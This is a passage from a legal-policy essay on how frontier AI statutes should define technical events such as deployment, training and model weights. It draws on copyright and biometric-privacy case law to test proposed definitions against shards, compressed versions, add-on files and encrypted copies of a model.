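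The Act allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion if the case covered as many as 9,500 current and former employees. At $1,000 each, that is about 1,800 violations per employee. If each employee could recover $1,000 only once, the total would be $9.5 million. A penalty for each call to an AI model would multiply the same way, but much faster.

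The majority acknowledged that such an award could ruin a business, but said that the Act appears to make damages discretionary, so a trial judge could award less. It invited the legislature to clarify its intent. In 2022 a jury had found that the railway company BNSF violated the Act 45,600 times by collecting truck drivers' fingerprints, and the trial judge had awarded $5,000 for each violation, or $228 million in total. After *Cothron*, the judge ruled that damages were discretionary and ordered a new trial on them, and the parties settled for $75 million.

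Illinois amended the Act on August 2, 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which that person can recover once. The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment did not change what counts as collecting, so every scan still needs consent, which people can now give by electronic signature.

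The legislature did not say whether the amendment applied to pending lawsuits. In November 2024, one federal trial judge in Illinois held that the amendment only clarified what the Act had always meant, while another held that it changed the law and did not apply to earlier conduct. In 2025 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, agreed to hear appeals on the question.

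## Drafting methods the cases suggest, and whether they suit AI safety law

Illinois amended its biometric privacy statute only after a court had read the word "collect" literally and a hamburger chain had put its possible damages at more than $17 billion. People who draft frontier AI laws could try to learn from such cases before anyone sues. The case for doing so is an argument from analogy with four premises:

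1. Frontier AI statutes attach legal duties to technical events, such as training a model or deploying it.
2. Those events have momentary versions.
3. Courts have already had to decide whether momentary events in a machine count in law.
4. The courts' solutions can guide people who draft frontier AI statutes.

### How far the analogy holds

Many duties in these statutes do not depend on a technical event. Miranda Bogen observes in her chapter on SB 53 in an Aspen Digital handbook that the act mostly regulates companies rather than particular models (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Technologies of our Time*). Once a company counts as a large frontier developer, it has to follow its published safety framework whatever computation its chips are performing.

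Technical events still determine which companies the law covers and when some duties begin. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, for example, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it within 72 hours. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed basing regulation less on models and more on the large businesses that develop them, much as American law regulates insurers and financial firms. Such a statute would rarely need to define "copy" or "deployment".

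The premise about momentary versions fits some events better than others. Nobody can train a frontier model in a moment. A cluster that performs 10^20 useful operations a second would need a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to reach the 10^26 operations at which California and the House bill set their thresholds. Each training step is brief, but the total matters, so the danger is that a developer will split up the work. But a thief with a ten-gigabit connection could copy the weights of the running example's one-terabyte model in under fifteen minutes and keep them for good.

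The courts have dealt with the same memory chips but asked different questions about them, and none of their decisions would bind a judge reading SB 53. The cases are also a better guide to what goes wrong in drafting than to what works, because wording that nobody litigates produces no judgments.

A modest version of the argument seems right. Drafters can learn from the Cablevision case that a statute with a time limit should specify what to time, but not that 1.2 seconds is too short to matter when somebody is stealing weights. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) made a compatible point about California's plans in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, arguing that different AI policies call for different inclusion criteria. Drafters can borrow a method from copyright and still adapt it to their own law's purpose.

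### Where the analogy strains

Copyright protects an author's expression, whereas frontier AI laws try to prevent disasters. The House bill defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Copyright law can ignore a tenth of a second of television because it cannot replace the programme. But a safety law may need to cover a tenth of a second of access to model weights, because a thief could string enough such moments together.

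This is a good reason not to carry over the courts' answers, but a weaker reason to reject their methods, since judges have used similar ones outside copyright. Germany's constitutional court treated every number-plate scan as an interference and then asked which scans the police could justify. This is close to the European approach to temporary copies. The difference in purpose does affect which mistakes are worse. If a court wrongly excuses a copy, the author loses money, but the theft of model weights cannot be undone. A definition that protects weights should therefore err towards breadth, though one that only sets a report's due date need not.

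American copyright law also has fair use, which lets judges excuse sensible conduct that a broad definition would otherwise prohibit. Frontier AI laws have nothing so general. The House bill contains a good-faith exception, but it covers only reasonable misstatements in a transparency report. This gap may matter less because only the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could sue for civil penalties under the bill, so no competitor could use it as MAI used copyright against repair firms. But companies cannot easily plan around the chance that officials will choose not to sue. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, warn that companies unsure of a rule's scope may comply too much out of caution, or too little by accident. A drafter who adopts a broad definition should therefore write the exemptions as well.

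A law that mainly requires paperwork can reasonably define reportable incidents broadly, as long as trivial reports don't make the serious ones hard to find. Perzanowski notes that copyright's statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, while a company wrongly covered by a reporting rule only has to write a report.

This method works less well when one definition serves several purposes. In the House bill, the term "frontier model" determines which models are subject to reports and audits, and also which are subject to emergency orders the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for 90 days at a time. Copyright law's definition of "fixed" has the same problem because it determines both which works qualify for protection and who infringes.

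Criminal provisions need clearer wording because people must be able to tell what is forbidden. Judge Torruella made that point for Councilman, and American courts usually resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. According to Rep. Trahan's office, wilful violations of an emergency order under the House bill would be crimes, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. Each order must state its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it, which reduces the problem of fair warning. In other provisions, a legislature can use a broad term for the reporting duty and a narrower one, with a requirement of knowledge, for the crime.

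### Duration thresholds

A duration threshold excludes any state that lasts less than a set or described time. American copyright law sets one with the words "more than transitory duration". The Second Circuit used it to exclude Cablevision's buffers without a list of exempt machines.

The phrase has been a poor guide for anyone else. Perzanowski reasons from why copyright requires fixation and puts the line somewhere in the range of days, weeks or months. The same phrase can apparently support a limit of several minutes or several weeks.

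Stating a minimum duration in the statute would remove doubt about how long a copy must last to count, but it would make evasion easier. If a statute ignored any weights held for less than a second, a cloud host could overwrite and reload them every 0.9 seconds and serve customers as before. The drafter would also have to specify whether the time is measured separately for each piece of data or for the whole model. Duration thresholds seem best suited to equipment that only passes data along, because its owner has no reason to keep reloading the same data.

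### Broad rules with exemptions

A broad rule with an exemption counts every instance and then excuses those that meet listed conditions. The European Union treats temporary copies this way. Its courts rarely have to decide whether a copy is too brief to count, and they can ask more useful questions, such as whether the source was lawful. The main drawback is that anything the exemption misses stays within the rule. Infopaq, for example, needed permission because its otherwise automatic process ended with a printed sheet.

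The *MAI* decision shows what happens when the exemption arrives late. Congress took five years to protect repair firms, and it protected no one else. Perzanowski describes a later case about the online game World of Warcraft, whose publisher, Blizzard, barred players from using software that played the game for them. In 2008 a federal trial court in Arizona held that players who did so infringed copyright, because they loaded the game into RAM outside the terms of their licence. Breaking Blizzard's rule therefore counted as copyright infringement for two years, until the Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling in 2010 and treated the ban as a contractual promise.

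An AI statute could repeat this mistake if it regulated every act of loading model weights and exempted "authorised" ones. Whether someone had broken the law would then depend on the developer's contracts. A safer exemption would be based on facts the regulator can check, such as whether the equipment's operator can run the model.

### Functional wording

Functional wording describes what an act achieves without specifying the mechanism. Justice Breyer reasoned this way in *Aereo*, treating a service that used thousands of tiny antennas like cable television because viewers could not tell the difference. A federal trial court in California had applied similar reasoning to RAM copies in 1994, asking what a copy does, and could do, while it exists.

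This method appeals for safety law because a thief or a customer rarely cares which kind of memory holds a model. But as Justice Scalia pointed out in his dissent, a company may not know until the judgment whether its service is close enough to what the legislature had in mind. Aereo faced this uncertainty even though its lawyers had planned around a real precedent.

A statute can reduce the uncertainty by setting explicit limits on functional terms. The House bill defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for certain uses, but excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could still dispute what "available" means, but can be fairly sure that an outside safety test does not count as deployment.

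### Actor rules

An actor rule identifies who performs an automated act. The Copyright Act has no general actor rule, so judges created the volitional conduct requirement. Under it, Netcom was not directly liable for messages it had not chosen, and companies had a test that their engineers could apply. But the requirement assigns responsibility to whoever gives the command, so a company can shift responsibility to its customers by having them press a button to start the process.

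The torrent-site case suggests a better rule, based on control. The federal discovery rule applied there covers material within a party's "possession, custody, or control", so the site's operators could not end their duty to save visitors' requests by moving the requests to another company's servers. A frontier AI statute could likewise place a security duty on anyone who controls access to the weights, whichever company owns the building that houses them.

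Control has its own weakness because two companies can share it. A statute should specify whether each then owes the full duty. Otherwise, the developer and the cloud host will each have reason to say the other is responsible.

### Aggregation rules

An aggregation rule counts split or repeated acts together, so that none avoids the law by being judged separately. Judges have done this without a written rule. They added up the fragments in a decoder's memory in *Premier League* and the separate transmissions in *Aereo*. They did not, however, add up the time that pieces of a programme spent in Cablevision's buffers.

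California's definition of a frontier model contains an aggregation rule that counts the computing power used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Bogen points out that earlier thresholds usually counted only the initial training, so developers could more easily stay under them by moving work to a later stage. She also lists models that the total may still miss, such as small models "distilled" from a larger one (trained to imitate it) and groups of small models that are more capable together.

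An aggregation rule needs limits on whose acts it adds together and over what period. The Court of Appeal in London declined to add up half a million brief face scans because each person had suffered only a negligible interference. At the other extreme, a rule that added together every company's work on a model, with no time limit, would attribute all of the original developer's training to the last small customer to work on the model.

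### Stated units of violation

Courts know how to count breaches when a statute states the unit of violation. Illinois's biometric law did not state one clearly until the legislature amended it after *Cothron*.

Under the House bill, penalties for most breaches accrue daily. A developer that published its transparency report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, however many questions its model had answered. Daily counting keeps the penalty in proportion to the delay and stops a court from treating each answer as a separate offence.

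A coarse unit of violation gives a company less reason to stop, because once it has broken a rule on a given day, breaking it again that day adds no penalty. The bill is also unclear about how to count a single act with lasting effects. A false statement in a report might be one violation, or a violation that continues for as long as the report stays online.

### Who can change the words

A power to update lets someone revise a definition without new legislation. The history of copyright law supports including one, since repair firms had to wait for an act of Congress. Bullock and colleagues give another supporting example, from export controls. In the 1990s the United States defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure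 itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An official who can change only the threshold cannot fix that problem.

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. A definition enacted this way is harder to challenge in court. The weakness is delay, because a legislature can ignore good advice for years. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the computing threshold from 2027.

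The House bill would give an Under Secretary of Commerce real rulemaking power, though its sponsors call it "narrow". Within 180 days of enactment, the official would have to issue criteria for when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification", which requires a new transparency report before or at deployment. The official would also have to review the computing, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. Any increase in a threshold would require public notice and comment, and would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

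The official can raise the thresholds but not lower them, which can conflict with the bill's own instructions. The official must aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms halved the computing power that a dangerous model needs, from just over 10^26 operations to just over 5 × 10^25, the official would need to lower the threshold to follow these instructions but would have no power to do so. European law is more flexible. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds and gives algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons for doing so.

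Neither American approach deals well with a change in where capability comes from. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that rules based on the scale of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, would miss gains from models that reason for longer while answering. Bogen doubts that California's threshold counts the computing used for this reasoning. The California department could at least recommend a new measure, whereas the Under Secretary could not adopt one under the power to raise thresholds.

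### *Loper Bright* and the small electric motor

For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if they would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

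Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with a dispute about motors. Congress let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would probably pick the better of the two readings.

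As Bullock and colleagues explain, Congress can still expressly direct an agency to define a particular term, but relying on the agency to fill gaps that Congress left without comment has become risky. The introduction to the Aspen Digital handbook therefore goes too far in claiming that lawmakers "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

The House bill expressly directs the Under Secretary to set criteria for "substantial modification", so those criteria would have clear statutory authority. It gives no such direction for "deploy" or "model weight". If the Under Secretary announced that loading weights onto a cloud host's chips was deployment, a court could disagree. Even before *Loper Bright*, the Second Circuit found the Copyright Office's reading of "fixed" unpersuasive.

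The words Congress enacts therefore matter more, including how they treat momentary events. Different courts may read the same words differently, as the Ninth and Second Circuits did with RAM. Delegating broadly to an agency is also risky. The Institute for Law & AI notes that defining "frontier AI" could in some settings count as a "major question", for which the Supreme Court requires clear authority from Congress. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on administrative procedure, so it does not control how state courts treat agencies in California or New York.

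### Laws that avoid the term

Nicholas Garcia, who wrote the closing chapter of the Aspen Digital handbook, recommends that lawmakers sometimes do without a definition of AI. He sees the persistent difficulty of writing one that is hard to evade but doesn't cover ordinary software as a sign that AI is not a stable legal category. Many of the harms that worry lawmakers, such as discrimination and unsafe products, are older than AI, and a law can prohibit them whatever technology causes them.

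His examples are laws that fitted the technology of their day too closely. American telecommunications law was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, which made networks that send data in packets hard to classify. Early internet copyright rules relied on a central company that could take material down, so they suited large platforms better than peer-to-peer networks.

Garcia recommends laws that do not need the term, whereas Congress used "transitory duration" in 1976 without defining it. Fifty years later, it is still unclear whether a copy that lasts ten seconds exceeds that duration. Bullock and colleagues think an undefined "frontier model" would leave a law's scope "unacceptably uncertain", and the history of RAM copies supports them.

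Frontier AI laws probably cannot follow Garcia's advice completely, because their purpose is to single out a few developers before any harm occurs, but they can follow it for some duties. Under the House bill, large developers would send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Because the summaries are due on a schedule, no one has to decide whether a model that ran for half a second was in use.

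### The methods and their known failures

| Method | Source case | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Duration threshold | *Cartoon Network* (Cablevision's buffers) | The statute gives no length of time, and timing each piece separately lets a whole work pass through |
| Broad rule with exemption | *Infopaq*, and *MAI* before Congress added an exemption | Routine acts remain covered until somebody writes an exemption that fits them |
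| Functional wording | *Aereo* | Companies cannot be sure beforehand which services it covers |
| Actor rule | *Netcom* and *Cartoon Network* | Responsibility passes to whoever gives the command |
| Aggregation rule | *Premier League* and *Aereo* | Without stated limits, courts disagree about what to add up, as *Bridges* and the German number-plate case show |
| Stated unit of violation | *Cothron*, where the statute lacked a clear one | Counting every scan produced a possible $17 billion bill, while a coarse unit makes repeat breaches free |
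| Power to update | Supercomputer export controls (a regulatory example) | Officials kept revising the number until the measure itself was obsolete |

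## Defining model weights

No court has yet interpreted "model weight" in a safety statute. Copyright judges, however, have had to decide what weights are, because photographers and songwriters claim that trained models contain copies of their works. The judges had to ask whether an object still contains something whose form has been completely changed. Drafters who want a law to cover split, compressed or encrypted weights face much the same problem.

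### The photographs behind Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Stability admitted that at least some of Getty's photographs were in the training data. Getty dropped its claim about the training in closing submissions, so the trial judge, Joanna Smith, never decided whether the training infringed.

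Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model. British law restricts commercial dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy", and an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Stability had put several versions of the weights on a public website, and people in Britain may have downloaded them millions of times.

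Stability's first defence was that an article must be a physical object. Smith rejected this in November 2025 because Parliament had defined copying to include electronic storage "in any medium", and because authors would lose protection if the law did not keep up with new kinds of storage. She also discussed *Sony v. Ball* (2004), in which an English judge had held that a RAM chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second it contained a copyrighted work. English law, like EU law, sets no minimum duration for a copy.

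Stability succeeded with its second defence, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store the photographs. Getty replied that, under the statute, only the way the article was made matters, and that training had copied the photographs, if only briefly, while producing the weights. Smith answered that the chip in *Sony v. Ball* had held a copy at least for a moment, whereas the finished weights never had. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

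Getty's argument from the statute's purpose is harder to dismiss. Parliament restricted imports so that companies could not copy works abroad and then sell the results in Britain, and a developer that trains overseas and distributes the weights in Britain seems to do this. Smith replied that Parliament cannot have meant to cover a model that is not a copy, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. But Getty's reading has no obvious limit. If an article infringes because its maker used unlawful copies, a textbook written with the help of unlawfully photocopied papers might infringe too, even if it repeats none of their words.

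Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds in a short High Court ruling on December 16, 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She called the issue a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and noted that no court had considered it before. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Its judgment will leave some questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests, in particular because Getty had abandoned its claim about training.

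### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song's chorus were, and it gave altered but clearly recognisable versions of the lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data of the two models in question, but said that GEMA had provoked the answers.

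To show that a user can make a model produce lyrics it does not contain, OpenAI wrote a riddle of thirteen questions whose short answers, put together, formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA. If producing such lyrics takes such careful steering, a model that produces lyrics in reply to a plain request probably contains them.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025) that the models' parameters contained copies of the lyrics. EU law covers reproduction in any form and for any duration, so it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as numbers that make certain words probable. An MP3 file is a copy of a song even though compression discards much of the sound. It also did not matter that each song was scattered across the parameters,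 since some JPEG files scatter a picture's data in a similar way. GEMA did not have to identify a separate block of numbers for each song, and the judges saw no need to settle exactly how a model memorises.

Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI because it covered copies made while assembling the training data, but not the training of the model itself. The judges reasoned that copies inside a finished model serve no further analysis.

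Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the judges stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating incidental memorisation as copying, and that they undermined the purpose of the mining exception. The first objection is weaker, because a copy made by accident is still a copy. The second became stronger on July 31, 2026, when the same court ruled against the music generator Suno in another GEMA case. In that judgment, LG München I (2026) said that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Large models memorise more than small ones, so an exception this limited might be of little use to frontier developers.

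The Suno case also involved the location of weights. Suno is based in the United States and trained its model there, but for German users it stored the model on an outside provider's servers in Germany. The judges held that the songs were in the parameters and the parameters were on those servers, so Suno had reproduced the songs in Germany. They contrasted this storage with the fragments of football broadcasts in a decoder's memory, which new fragments constantly overwrite. Late in the case, Suno said it no longer kept any weights in Germany. The judges disregarded the statement as too late, and added that it would not have been enough without a binding promise backed by a penalty.

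Suno also argued that its model was far too small to hold its training data. The judges found this irrelevant, because GEMA only had to show that the model had memorised six songs. Neither Munich ruling is final. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that the OpenAI judgment was still under appeal on the day of the Suno ruling. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion on Google's chatbot is unlikely to help the appeal judges much, because he treated the questions about training as hypothetical.

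### What memorisation means

The U.S. Copyright Office similarly concluded in its 2025 report on AI training that whether weights raise an issue under the reproduction right depends on whether the model has memorised a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. The same weights could therefore be a copy of a famous song but not of an obscure one. If they do contain the famous song, a cloud host that loads them may also be copying the song.

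The Munich judges cited *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025), by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann. Under the paper's definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. A model that only imitates a songwriter's style or reproduces a few common phrases from the songs has not memorised them. Memorisation is a property of the model and does not depend on what users ask, so a filter that blocks lyrics in a chatbot's answers does not undo it.

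The Munich court's standard of proof was looser than this definition. The judges described memorisation as a complete transfer of the training data into the parameters, but they accepted altered lyrics as evidence of it. Some of GEMA's tests were also not quite neutral, because they used a customised chatbot whose instructions described it as an expert that knew all lyrics. Still, a model is very unlikely to reproduce long passages of nine songs by chance, and OpenAI's own riddle shows how much help a user would need to give without memorisation.

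The British and German decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Both courts asked whether the weights contained a copy. Getty had accepted that its photographs were not stored in the weights, whereas GEMA offered evidence that its lyrics were. A photographer who could get a model to produce near-exact copies of particular pictures might win in London even if Getty loses its appeal.

These cases are useful for a safety statute because the judges disregarded format. The Munich court treated numbers as lyrics because a machine could turn them back into lyrics. A legislature can treat a rounded or rearranged file as a model's weights for the same reason.

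### Moving a file piece by piece

Someone who transfers weights might claim to have moved them without copying them. ReDigi, an American company, made this argument about the downloaded songs that people resold on its marketplace. Copyright law lets the owner of a lawful copy sell it, so anyone may resell a used CD, but e-mailing a song leaves the seller with the original.

ReDigi's software tried to avoid this by splitting the song into blocks of about four thousand bytes. It copied one block, deleted it from the seller's computer, sent it to ReDigi's server and then started on the next. The seller and the server never had the whole song at the same time. ReDigi compared the file to a train that leaves one station and arrives at another.

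In *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc* (2018), the Second Circuit held that each resale made at least one unauthorised reproduction. Its central reasoning was that storing the file on ReDigi's server "creates a new phonorecord, which is a reproduction" (quoted in Stris, Brannen and Geyser, 2019). A phonorecord is the American term for an object that holds a sound recording. Deleting the seller's copy did not undo the new one. The court left in place an award of $3.5 million in damages.

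A developer that streams its weights to a host in small pieces, deleting each piece as it goes, has still given the host a new copy. Deleting the developer's files in the same way would not improve a thief's legal position, and it would harm the developer considerably more by leaving it without those files.

ReDigi's server ended up with the whole song, however, so the court did not have to consider pieces that nobody ever reassembles. The same court's earlier Cablevision decision did not settle that question either, because each piece in that case disappeared almost at once. Weights split across a host's machines may stay there for months, but no single machine ever holds all of them.

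### How regulators have defined weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs" in response to inputs. The order required developers of certain powerful models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

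Export controls used the same idea for a few months. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added entry 4E091 to its list of controlled items, so that companies would need a licence to send certain weights abroad. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, except those whose weights were already public. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement did not itself remove the entry from the regulations, and the department said a formal notice would follow.

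California's SB 53 narrowed the wording, defining a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is "adjusted through training" and "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". New York uses the same definition, and the House bill keeps its substance. The EU AI Act refers to a model's "parameters, including the weights" without defining either word.

All the American definitions describe a single number. Each weight in a model with a trillion of them helps determine the outputs, although changing one would usually make no noticeable difference. Whether this matters depends on the duty. In California, unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so nobody will have to report the theft of one number. The House bill has no such condition for access, so an engineer who saw a few weights in an error message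 without permission might trigger the 72-hour deadline. A court could avoid that result by reading "the weights" to mean all of them, but then stealing 99% of a model's weights would not count either.

### One model in eight forms

The developer's model in the running example has one trillion weights, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. Suppose that this file is a compressed version of a model trained with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight. The original then takes up two terabytes, and compressing it to 4 bits for each weight would reduce it to half a terabyte. With a ten-gigabit connection, a thief would need about 27 minutes to copy the original and under seven minutes to copy the smallest version.

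**Shards.** The host divides the original into 100 shards of 20 gigabytes each and puts them on separate machines. One shard cannot answer a question on its own because it holds only part of the model and must exchange results with the other shards. But every number in it is a numerical parameter in a frontier model, so all the American definitions cover it. They would also cover a thousand of its weights held in a router for a millisecond.

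A definition that required every shard would be easy to evade. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al., 2024) found that removing up to half of the layers from several open language models caused little loss on question-answering tests. A thief with 95 of 100 shards may therefore have most of the model's capabilities, depending on how the host divided it. The thief might also train replacements for the other five for far less than the original model cost.

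**Compressed versions.** The usual way to compress weights is to round them. For each group of weights the software chooses a scale s and stores only the whole number

q = round(w / s)

and later uses s·q in place of the original weight w. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.0371 becomes 4, and the software reads it back as 0.04. Four bits can store only sixteen different values, so nearly every number in the file changes.

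Someone trying to evade California's definition could argue that training never adjusted the rounded weights, because a rounding program produced them afterwards. That reading would be perverse, since they are still the trained weights at lower precision, but the wording allows it. The older federal wording left no room for this argument because it did not mention training. The Munich court's comparison with MP3 files also weighs against this argument.

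**Add-on files.** A developer can change how a model behaves without storing a new version of every weight. A common method leaves each large grid of weights W as it is and trains two much smaller grids, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, a common choice, the add-on contains 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. The add-on cannot be used without the model it was trained for.

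All the numbers in an add-on come from training and help determine the outputs. If the add-on belongs to a frontier model, the definitions in California, New York and the House bill probably cover it, even if it is trivial. The dental practice that fine-tuned a frontier model on appointment messages would then have produced "model weights", and stealing its small file could count as unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. Another add-on of the same size might remove the model's refusals to help with weapons, so drafters cannot use size to separate trivial add-ons from dangerous ones.

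Encrypted weights look like random data. Until someone decrypts the file, its numbers do not determine a model's outputs, so none of the American definitions clearly covers it. That result is sensible if the thief has no key. But the key may be only 32 bytes long and is not a model parameter, so a thief who took the encrypted file in March and the key in June might not have taken "weights" on either occasion.

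California's data breach law requires a business to notify people if someone steals their unencrypted personal data, or their encrypted data along with the key. An AI statute could adopt the same rule for model weights.

**Distilled models.** A company could train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. The small model has its own weights and none of the large one's. SB 53 covers them only if the small model is itself a frontier model. To treat them as the large model's weights, a legislature would need a rule like the one Getty proposed, which depends on how somebody made the article rather than what it contains. Such a rule would be far too broad, because people already use chatbots' answers to train many ordinary models.

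None of the American definitions of model weights refers to storage, fixation or transitory duration. A number held in RAM for half a second is as much a numerical parameter as one on a disk, so a host cannot avoid the definitions by streaming weights directly into its chips. Adding a time limit would let hosts avoid them this way.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, describes keeping unreleased parameters encrypted in storage and decrypting them for use only into volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power is cut. This makes theft harder, but the weights must be readable in memory to run, so a law that ignored volatile memory would leave out the place where they are most exposed.

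### A definition built on function, completeness and control

The American wording fails mostly because it defines a single number, when what lawmakers want to protect is the ability to run the model. A definition could instead describe that ability and then specify who has it:

> The weights of a frontier model are data that encode its parameters, in any format or precision, from which a competent engineer could run the model with most of its capabilities. An incomplete set counts if the engineer could restore those capabilities with less than 1% of the model's original training compute. Parts count as one set if one person, or several people acting together, acquire them at once or over time and keep them. A person holds the weights if that person can read or copy them, or can decide who else may do so, regardless of who owns the machines.

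The 1% figure is only an illustration. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1% is 10^24 operations, which a cluster performing 10^20 useful operations a second would finish in under three hours. A thief who needs only that much more computing has, for practical purposes, stolen the model.

The control clause refers to reading and copying the weights and deliberately leaves out running the model. A customer who types a question causes the model to run but cannot read the weights or send them anywhere, and such remote use needs its own definition. The clause depends on what a person can do with the weights, regardless of what the person knows, so a host cannot escape it by never checking what its machines contain.

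The table compares this definition with the earlier ones. "Covered" means the data would count as model weights, whether or not any duty applies.

| Form of the model | 2023 executive order | California and New York | Function, completeness and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-gigabyte shard | Covered | Covered | Not covered on its own |
| All 100 shards on one host's machines | Covered | Covered | Covered |
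| 4-bit compressed version | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if it keeps most capabilities |
| Add-on file for a frontier model | Covered | Probably covered | Covered only with the model it modifies |
| Encrypted file, without the key | Probably not | Probably not | Not covered |
| Encrypted file, with the key | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Small distilled model | Covered, as its own weights | Not covered | Not covered |
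| Whole model in a host's memory for half a second | Covered | Covered | Covered, if the host can read or copy it |

The word "keep" in the completeness clause excludes telephone companies that only transmit the weights. All 100 shards may pass through one company's network during a transfer, and without that word the company would count as having the whole model. A company that passes on each shard and keeps none has only separate shards. The shards are also normally encrypted, so the company could not read them.

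The last row also depends on how the host has set up its machines. Some chips can encrypt their memory so that even the company operating them cannot read it. If a host used this encryption properly, the developer would hold the weights and the host would not, so the definition gives hosts a reason to install these chips. A court might still have trouble deciding how strong the protection must be, because researchers regularly find ways around it.

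### What the definition would still miss

A thief who takes one shard a week has not taken the weights until enough shards have accumulated, so the developer's duty to report might begin only when it is too late to stop the theft. A shard takes 16 seconds to copy over the ten-gigabit connection, so even copying "over time" may take only half an hour. A statute could solve this by using the full definition to determine who has to protect the weights, and a separate reporting rule to cover any unauthorised copying of, say, 1% of the file. The reporting rule would not apply to the engineer with the error message, but it would cover the theft of the first shard.

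"Most of its capabilities" is vague. A developer can test a compressed version of its own model in advance, but it may not know how a thief has compressed a stolen one. Capabilities also don't decline evenly. Heavy rounding might leave a model poor at advanced mathematics but still able to write malicious software. If the purpose is to prevent disasters, the regulator should list the capabilities that count, which again raises the problem of updating.

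The definition also includes weights that the developer has deliberately published, for which security duties make no sense. The export-control entry excluded public weights, and an AI statute should too, but only if the developer published them. Otherwise a thief could end the legal protection by posting the file online. The exclusion would also leave dangerous add-ons for published models outside the statute, because nobody has to protect the models they modify, even though anyone who obtained such an add-on could use it immediately.

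Sometimes two companies will hold the same weights. In the running example, the developer can order the host to delete them and the host's administrators can read them in memory, so both have control. The proposed definition doesn't specify which of them must report a theft. A legislature could require both to report, which would create some duplicate paperwork, or it could put the duty on the developer and require the host to tell the developer within a day. The host is more likely to notice the theft, but under the current American definitions of a frontier developer it usually has no duty to tell the government.

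## Defining training

Under California's SB 53, a number is a model weight only if training has adjusted it, and a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model or started to. SB 53 does not define "train" or "training", and neither does New York's act or the House bill. All three set a threshold number of arithmetic operations and name some of the work that counts towards it. Companies and courts have to decide whether other work counts, and whether a change to the weights that lasts only as long as a conversation is training.

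### The counting rules

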